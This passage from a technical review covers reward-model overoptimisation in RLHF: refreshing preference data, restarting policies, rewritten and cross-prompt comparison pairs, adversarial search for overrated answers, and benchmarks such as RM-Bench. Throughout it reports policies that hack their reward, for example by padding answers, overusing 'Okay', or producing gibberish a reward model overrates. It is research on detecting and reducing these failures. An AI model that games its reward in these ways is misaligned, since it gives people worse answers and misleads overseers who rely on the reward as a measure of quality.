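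Combining reward models was less useful than combining data. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging scores or weights did no better than using the newest model alone. With the 160-million-parameter models, using the reward models' average or lowest score came close to the best configuration by the fourth round, but the developer has to run every reward model during training.

### Restarting the policy

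Restarting from the original model was the most robust choice. When training continued from the latest policy, overoptimisation in the second round did lasting damage, and the average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Runs that selected comparisons the same way but restarted from the original model improved in every round, so the difference came from the starting policy.

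Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety. After long training, a policy gives nearly the same answer every time, so reinforcement learning has few alternatives to choose from. A better reward model can't make a good answer more probable if the policy never writes it. Blending the weights from the start and end of the previous round gave better results, which improved steadily, but it couldn't fix the runs that had gone badly wrong.

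A policy that has learned to exploit its reward model is still worth sampling from. Its answers contain the exploits that the next reward model must learn to reject, so a developer can collect comparisons on them and then discard the policy. However, restarting means that each round must relearn everything, which limits how far the policy can improve.

### An earlier prediction

Gao and colleagues studied only single rounds, with a 6-billion-parameter gold model and learned models from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, but they used their results to predict what refreshing would do. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

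$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL distance. The constant $a$ sets how steeply the score rises, and $b$ sets how strongly overoptimisation pulls it back down. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal share of the distance and the constants stay the same, the final score becomes

$$R_k(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d + b \ln k)$$

At a given total distance, the second round therefore adds $0.69\,bd$, the third $0.41\,bd$ and the fourth $0.29\,bd$. This matches the flattening that Wolf's team later saw, but it may be a coincidence, because the formula assumes that each round continues from the last policy and works as well as the first. In their simulation, continuing from the last policy was the option that failed.

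Refreshing leaves $a$ unchanged in this formula, so it doesn't help with every kind of error. Gao and colleagues use length to illustrate two kinds. In one, longer answers are always better in the training data, and the reward model applies this rule to lengths where it no longer holds. The researchers had seen policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. They expect errors of this kind to account for most of $b$, which refreshing counteracts.

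In the other case, length correlates with quality only because informative answers tend to be longer, and a policy that selects for length gets longer answers that are no more informative. They expect this to act like random noise in the reward, which lowers $a$. That conclusion depends on $a$ staying constant. Fresh comparisons would include some of these long, uninformative answers, so a rater who noticed the padding could correct this error too.

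### Errors that the raters share

The simulation can't show what happens when the rater doesn't notice padding, because it treats the gold model's score as the measure of quality. In an invented example, the gold model scores the longer of two equally good answers 0.5 higher, and the learned model scores it 0.9 higher. At a KL coefficient of 0.1, training multiplies the longer answer's relative probability by $e^9$, or about 8,100. A perfect refresh lowers the learned advantage to 0.5, which closes the gap between the learned and gold scores and reduces the factor to 148. But if the original model wrote both answers equally often, the longer one still makes up 99% of the policy's output.

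The gold model that Wolf and colleagues used may well prefer longer answers, since AlpacaFarm's human raters tended to choose them. The study measured gold scores but not length or formatting, so longer answers could account for part of the improvement. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their own simulation is that it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

The researchers could modify the simulation by adding a known length bonus when the gold model labels the comparisons and leaving it out when the gold model scores the finished policy. The remaining gap would show how much of a shared bias survives each round.

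Refreshing can be slow to work even when the rater doesn't favor the cue. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that when an irrelevant feature was correlated with quality, a similar loop kept amplifying the feature in the early rounds. The loop largely suppressed it only in the fifth round, when the win rate also rose more slowly.

### Updating the reward during training

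A developer can update the reward model while the policy is still training, rather than waiting for the end of a round. Asghari, Chute and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro as the simulated rater. One of their methods, which closely resembles the best configuration from the four-round study, keeps all comparisons and restarts both models every 25,600 votes. It did much better than collecting the same number of votes on the original model's answers.

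Their most efficient method updates both models after every 64 votes and collects them on the pairs the reward model is least certain about. With fewer than 20,000 votes, it matched the result of 200,000 votes on the original model's answers. The method never restarts the policy. Earlier methods of this kind collapsed partway through training, but the team prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal, so restarting is not the only way to keep a policy from going wrong. The simulated rater that supplied the votes also judged the final answers, and the team did not measure length or formatting, so the experiment provides no evidence about bias in the rater.

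Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, did measure length, though their reward comes from example answers instead of comparisons. A simple classifier scores an answer higher the more it resembles examples written by GPT-5.1 and the less it resembles the policy's own answers. Length is one of its eight features. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with the classifier either frozen or regularly retrained on the policy's latest answers.

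| Reward | Average length in tokens | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, with length | 574 → 1,480 | 58.1% |
| Retrained, with length | about 648 | 85.8% |
| Frozen, without length | not reported | 83.7% |
| Retrained, without length | not reported | 84.6% |

The example answers averaged 532 tokens. The frozen classifier had learned that longer answers looked more like the examples, so the policy kept lengthening its answers far beyond that average. Retraining the classifier stopped this because very long answers were by then more likely to come from the policy than from the examples. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided the win rates, and Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that its style or length preferences may explain part of the gain.

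This is a favourable case for refreshing because the examples have a fixed length, whereas raters might come to prefer padding. In the last two rows, removing length from the reward worked about as well as retraining. Removing length is easy with eight named features but much harder with an ordinary reward model.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a similar approach for a deployed model. The reward model favoured longer outputs regardless of the quality of the reasoning, and fixes made before training, such as more varied data, often failed to prevent the policy from exploiting this. The company therefore monitored length during training and recalibrated the reward model whenever answers grew longer without becoming more successful. The report gives no figures for how well this worked.

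The source of an update's new information determines what the update can correct. *Cooper* (2025) updates both the policy and the reward model on tasks whose answers a program can check, so a rater's taste has less influence. Other methods do not collect new votes. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) trains the reward model on pairs of answers from the current policy and its predecessor. The newer answer apparently counts as the better one, in which case training would treat any style that has spread since the last round as an improvement.

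Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old votes but give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. If training has made each answer in a pair three times as probable, the pair counts nine times as much. This method outperformed standard RLHF on summaries and chatbot answers. However, if the original data contain only a few padded answers, how the reward model scores padding will depend on those few votes, and any bias in them will count for more.

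Some habits are hard to correct with comparisons. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model as a counsellor, using a reward model built from psychologists' preferences. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%, while the score on an outside benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37. In a second experiment, on creative writing, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic". Retraining the reward model on the habits the team had discovered did not prevent reward hacking.

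A rater who sees two replies has no reason to object to a single "Okay". Its overuse is visible only across many replies, so even careful raters comparing fresh pairs may not penalise it. Baldo and colleagues instead had a language model read 32 answers together every five training steps and describe any habit that the reward seemed to favour. Another model then checked every new answer for the listed habits and deducted 0.5 points for each one it found. The policy's use of "Okay" kept growing until a penalty named it. With these penalties, the final benchmark score was 3.80 instead of 3.37 for counselling and 60.5 instead of 54.8 for creative writing.

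## Adversarial and matched comparisons

In a preference refresh, raters compare answers written by the current policy, but developers can also construct pairs deliberately. In ordinary preference data, style and quality vary together, so a reward model can often predict the votes from either one. An adversarial pair separates them by giving the worse answer the more attractive style. In a matched pair, the answers differ in only one feature. Developers usually know which answer should win because they built the pair, so the label depends less on a rater's taste.

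### What a reward model can learn from each pair

Suppose someone asks when the Berlin Wall fell. The plain correct answer is "1989". The polished wrong answer has a heading, bold dates and three paragraphs, but puts the fall in 1991. The polished correct answer is the same text with the right year. Ordinary preference data would mostly pair the polished correct answer with a plain wrong one, "1991", because stronger models tend to be both more accurate and better at presentation.

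Suppose two reward models score answers by adding points for correctness and polish. Model X gives 0.5 for correctness and 1.5 for polish, while model Y gives 2 for correctness and nothing for polish. The table shows each model's predicted probability that the first answer wins.

| Pair | Right label | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished correct, plain wrong | First wins | 88% | 88% |
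| Polished correct, polished wrong | First wins | 62% | 88% |
| Plain correct, polished wrong | First wins | 27% | 88% |
| Plain correct, polished correct | Tie | 18% | 50% |

Both models make the same prediction about the ordinary pair, so no number of such pairs could distinguish between them. Comparing the two polished answers raises the score for correctness but gives no information about polish.

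Training on pairs in which style and correctness conflict raises the model's score for correctness and lowers its score for polish. Too many of these pairs can lead the model to penalize polish. A model that gave no points for correctness and subtracted 2 for polish would still judge every conflicting pair correctly. Developers need to mix in ordinary pairs, which rule that model out.

The two correct answers need to be labelled a tie, so training moves the score for polish towards zero. This pair contains no information about correctness. The tie also reflects the developer's decision to give polish no value, which readers may disagree with.

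### Rewriting answers to change one attribute

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five cues: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. In the first test, GPT-4o added a cue to an answer and then removed it from its own rewrite. The team compared these two versions so that both were rewrites. Four open reward models preferred the longer version 60% of the time, whereas the majority of three human raters preferred it in 34% of pairs. For jargon, the figures were 48% and 21%.

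To build training pairs, the team took ordinary comparisons in which neither answer had the cue and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, leaving the winner unchanged. These pairs are adversarial rather than matched because the two answers still differ in whatever decided the original vote. The team then fine-tuned the four reward models on the new pairs, adding 250 ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena for structure and jargon. The last two columns give the change in percentage points. Disagreement is the share of test pairs in which the reward model and the human majority preferred different versions.

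| Cue | Rewritten pairs | Preference for the cue | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | 750 | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | 1,000 | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| List structure | 750 | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Sycophancy | 500 | −7.9 | +3.8 |

Each cue had just 100 test pairs, so only the improvements in agreement on vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would produce. The vagueness questions needed expertise, so three of the researchers supplied the votes, and that result also depends on their own judgement.

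Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the slight losses on structure and sycophancy to overcorrection. The reward models had favoured structured answers about as much as people did and sycophantic answers somewhat less, so there was no excess preference to remove. Training penalised both cues anyway, because the team put the cue in the rejected answer of every pair.

One reward model can unlearn several cues at once. After the model was trained on 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, its preference for longer answers fell from 60% to 45%, still above the human rate of 34%. The average RewardBench score dropped by about 0.9%. The team did not train a policy against any of the corrected models.

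A rewrite can also change more than the cue. In the paper's own example, the short answer is that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. GPT-4o's instructions for lengthening an answer were to change nothing else, but the longer version adds jogging, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and lower cortisol. A reward model that learns to reject such answers may learn to dislike specific detail along with padding. (The appendix also prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying slip, but if the team actually used that instruction, the structure test compared two structured answers.)

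Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, changed the quality of answers instead of their style. Their method, Crome, doesn't need a list of surface cues. It has four steps:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, names five attributes that make an answer good, such as factuality and relevance.
2. The same model rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse, and the better version becomes the winner.
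3. The team attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
4. A reward model trained on the original data scores the new pairs, and the team keeps those it gets wrong or is unsure about.

For a tie, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln \sigma(\Delta) + \ln \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores and $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss is smallest when the scores are equal.

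The quality rewrites can also change style, since a clearer answer may be longer. Step 3 partly corrects for this. When the two versions appear under an unrelated question, neither is useful, and the tie label penalizes the reward model for scoring the longer one higher.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried the more obvious kind of tie, between an answer and a paraphrase of it. Every kind of tie they tried improved on quality rewrites alone, but paraphrases did worse on RewardBench than unrelated questions. They point out that a change of style can alter the content, for example by dropping a qualification, which makes the tie label wrong.

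Crome uses far more data than the 500 to 1,000 pairs per cue that Bharadwaj and colleagues used. It started with about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, generated roughly eleven times as many new ones, and kept enough of them to bring the final dataset to about 3.5 times the original size. The quality of the rewriting model also matters. When a smaller open model, Gemma 3 27B, did the rewriting, the reward model's RewardBench score fell from 87.8% to 85.2%, still above the roughly 81% it scored without any added pairs.

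### Pairing answers across prompts

Developers can avoid rewriting answers by reusing answers to other prompts. In *RRM* (2024), Liu, Xiong and colleagues took the two answers to each prompt and added four answers from two other prompts. Six answers make 15 pairs, one of which is the original comparison. In eight pairs, only one answer is on topic, and it is labeled the winner. In the remaining six, neither answer is on topic, and the pair is labeled a tie.

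Style then predicts the label much less well. A long answer with bold text that won on its own prompt loses when it is paired with a different prompt. Two answers also appear together twice, once on their own prompt, where one is preferred, and once on a different prompt, where they tie. A reward model that ignored the prompt would give them the same scores both times, so it couldn't fit both labels. Singhal and colleagues had earlier tried a smaller version of this method to reduce length bias, adding only 25% more pairs, with mixed results.

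Liu and colleagues began with 700,000 comparisons from a mixture of open datasets and added new pairs. Most of the new pairs were too easy to be useful, so they scored a random half with an ordinary reward model and kept those on which its prediction was off by at least 20 points. The chosen answer was longer in about 60% of the original pairs, but the split was much closer to even in the final dataset of 2.4 million pairs.

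They then used DPO to train one policy on labels from an ordinary reward model and another on labels from the new one. With the new reward model, the average answer fell from 2,416 to 1,723 characters, and the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate rose from 33% to 52%. The uncorrected rate rose only from 41% to 43%, but this result is more convincing because AlpacaEval's judge favours length and the new answers were 29% shorter. A policy trained with ODIN's two-part reward wrote even shorter answers, but its uncorrected win rate was 37%.

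In another experiment, the team added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen answers and trained both kinds of reward model on the altered data. Each model then picked the best of 8 or 64 candidates, some of which began with the same phrase. The model trained on cross-prompt pairs picked answers with the phrase less often than the other model did, although nothing in its training identified the phrase as something to ignore.

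The method raised accuracy from 52% to 66% on RewardBench's harder chat questions and from 79% to 84% on safety, but lowered it from 95% to 91% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that style matters less in maths and code, where a program can often check the answer anyway.

Cross-prompt pairs probably do little to reduce sycophancy. They work on features that an answer keeps under any prompt, such as length or bold text. Whether an answer agrees with the user depends on what the user said, so that agreement is lost when the answer is moved to another prompt.

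Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with their own version of this method. The table shows the accuracy of three reward models based on Gemma 2 9B. The last column gives accuracy after edits that should not change which answer is better, such as paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks.

| Training data | New UltraFeedback votes | RewardBench | After edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
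| With cross-prompt pairs | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| With Crome's pairs | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

Neither method made much difference to accuracy on held-out votes from the original dataset. In those votes, style and quality still vary together, so a reward model loses little accuracy by relying on style. A developer who tested only on these votes would see little benefit from the added pairs.

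### Searching for answers that the reward model overrates

Rewriting and cross-prompt pairing both start from existing answers, which may not include the ones that would fool a reward model most. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an attacking policy to find them. Its reward depends on two reward models:

$$R_{\text{attack}} = R_1 - \lambda R_2 \quad \text{if } R_1 > T$$

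Here $R_1$ is the score from the reward model under attack, $R_2$ is the score from a second reward model, and $T$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to ordinary answers to the same prompt. Answers with $R_1$ below $T$ get a much lower reward. The attacking policy is therefore rewarded most for answers that score above average on $R_1$ and very low on $R_2$.

The team set $\lambda$ to around 10, so that a low score from the second model counts for much more than a high score from the first. With equal weights, the attack could end up with good answers that one model scored even higher than the other did. In a simulation where a large reward model judged quality, equal weights cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%.

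The attack worked on three leading reward models of the time and found a different weakness in each. Skywork-Reward 27B gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron 70B to long text with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to text without punctuation. Human annotators checked about 50 samples per model and confirmed that the overrated answer was worse than its rival in 100% of cases for Skywork-Reward, 83% for Llama-Nemotron and 79% for Nemotron 340B.

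To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these answers to its training data as rejected examples, each paired with an above-average ordinary answer. They trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the resulting policy worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike.

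The main benefit was that a policy could train against the repaired model for two to three times as many steps before its answers got worse, although its best answers were only slightly better than before. The process took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF, because each round trains another policy and another reward model.

The search can miss the surface cues that matter most. If both reward models overrate long answers, a padded answer scores well on both, so the attacking policy isn't rewarded for writing one. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which also applied to Anthropic's comparison of two reward models. An attack is therefore better at finding errors peculiar to one model, such as high scores for gibberish, than preferences that came from the raters. A second reward model trained on different votes might help, but only if the raters who cast them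 had different preferences.

### Tests built on the same principle

Benchmarks can also test whether a reward model favors style over correctness. In the main example from *RM-Bench* (2024), Liu, Yao and colleagues used a reward model to score three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which says the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the description wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01. Adding a vague clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version then raised its score by 0.19.

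RM-Bench has about 1,330 prompts on chat, code, maths and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, so a reward model can't do well just by recognising the stronger model's writing. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine pairs per prompt.

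The correct answer has the more elaborate style in three "easy" pairs, the same style as the incorrect answer in three "normal" pairs, and the less elaborate style in three "hard" pairs. A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three groups.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron 340B | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
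| FsfairX 8B | 86.5% | 71.3% | 43.3% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork-Reward had the highest average score of nearly 40 models, but it did worse than guessing on the hard pairs, in which the correct answer was the plainer one. Its accuracy on those pairs was 28% in maths and 31% in code. SOLAR, a chatbot, had the opposite bias and did better on the hard pairs than on the others.

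These scores date from October 2024, so they are weak evidence about today's reward models. *AdaJudge* (2026) still uses the benchmark. *HARVE* (2026) introduced a newer test with 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 patterns of reward hacking. It evaluated eight reward models and found similar problems, with severe failures in some categories.

RM-Bench's styles are not perfectly matched. In the chat questions, the detailed incorrect answers average 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351, so a preference for length also lowers accuracy on the "normal" pairs. Higher RM-Bench scores seem to go with better policies, but the evidence is limited. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four existing reward models with policies that another team had trained on the same preference data. The reward models' RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the policies' performance on other tasks (p = 0.07),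 compared with 0.21 for their RewardBench scores.

Matched pairs can also help repair a reward model without any further training. The last layer of a reward model multiplies its internal representation of an answer by a list of weights, $w$. HARVE uses a small set of pairs to find directions in that representation that separate hacked answers from good ones, then removes those directions from the weights. If the directions $v_i$ are at right angles and have length 1, the new weights are

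$$w' = w - \sum_i (w \cdot v_i)\, v_i$$

After the edit, moving along one of these directions no longer changes the score. The method made all eight models more robust overall than fine-tuning did and preserved their general ability. However, if a direction captures useful detail as well as padding, the edit removes the reward for both, a risk similar to that of a rewrite that changes too much.

### Cues that the builder didn't choose

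The OffsetBias reward model favored lists more after it was trained against other biases, which shows that a preference can grow when training doesn't target it. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) identified six biases in AI judges, including preferences for length, for concrete details such as figures and citations, and for familiar facts over what the user actually asked for.

OffsetBias is a dataset of 8,504 pairs in which the rejected answer is well written but wrong. For 3,062 of them, GPT-4 changed the instruction slightly and answered the changed version, which gave a fluent answer to the wrong question. For the rest, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate fault, such as a false fact or a missing part. The team had first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers with a particular bias, but it struggled to make them convincing enough. They also discarded pairs that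 two existing judges already got right.

The team added these pairs to part of FsfairX's original training data, trained a new reward model on the mixture and merged its weights with those of FsfairX. On the team's own test of the six biases, accuracy on length rose from 41% to 82%, but accuracy on familiar facts fell from 92% to 58%. The team tested each example in both orders. Each category has only 12 to 17 examples, so these figures are rough.

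On RM-Bench, a broader test, accuracy on hard pairs rose from 43.3% for FsfairX to 50.2% for OffsetBias, while accuracy on easy pairs fell by about two points. The improvement came mainly from chat, where average accuracy rose by ten points. Accuracy fell slightly in both maths and code.

On the matched pairs of Zhang and colleagues, untargeted preferences also changed. Answers with an affirmative opening such as "Sure" won 59.5% of the time with FsfairX but only 30.5% with OffsetBias, so the preference reversed and grew stronger. The win rate for emojis rose from 15% to 28%, which is closer to neutral. A likely reason for these changes is that the chosen and rejected answers in the training data came from different sources. GPT-4 wrote most of the rejected answers, so training would have lowered the scores of features more common in them than in the chosen answers and raised the scores of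 features less common in them.

Park and colleagues warn that a collection of counterexamples introduces the opposite bias, and they recommend using theirs only alongside ordinary preference data. Adding pairs in which a polished, correct answer wins would address the problem more directly, because the reward model could no longer get every constructed pair right by rejecting polished answers.

### Built pairs compared with a refresh

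Refreshing the data can reveal a habit that nobody has identified, but the two answers in a fresh pair usually differ in several ways, so the vote doesn't show which difference mattered. Deliberately constructed pairs can isolate a single difference, but they may not resemble anything the policy would write.

If raters prefer padding, collecting new votes from them reinforces the reward model's error. Researchers can instead construct comparison pairs and label them against the raters' preference. This helps when the raters are mistaken, but it makes the reward model worse when they have good reasons for their preference, as people may have had for preferring structured answers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test.

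Bukharin and colleagues come closest to combining the two, since they work in repeated rounds and look for errors in the newest reward model each time. But their attacking policy is separate from the policy the developer wants to improve, and no one votes on the attacking policy's answers before they go into the training data. None of the five teams that built training pairs by rewriting, re-pairing or searching collected new human votes to train on.

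A fuller combination would change one feature in each of the current policy's answers and ask raters to compare the two versions. This would also help when a policy has almost stopped writing one kind of answer. In the earlier refresh example, only about 130 of 10,000 ordinary pairs contained both a padded and a concise answer. A developer could get as many such pairs with only 130 votes by cutting the padding from 130 of the policy's answers. Those votes would show whether the raters wanted the padding.
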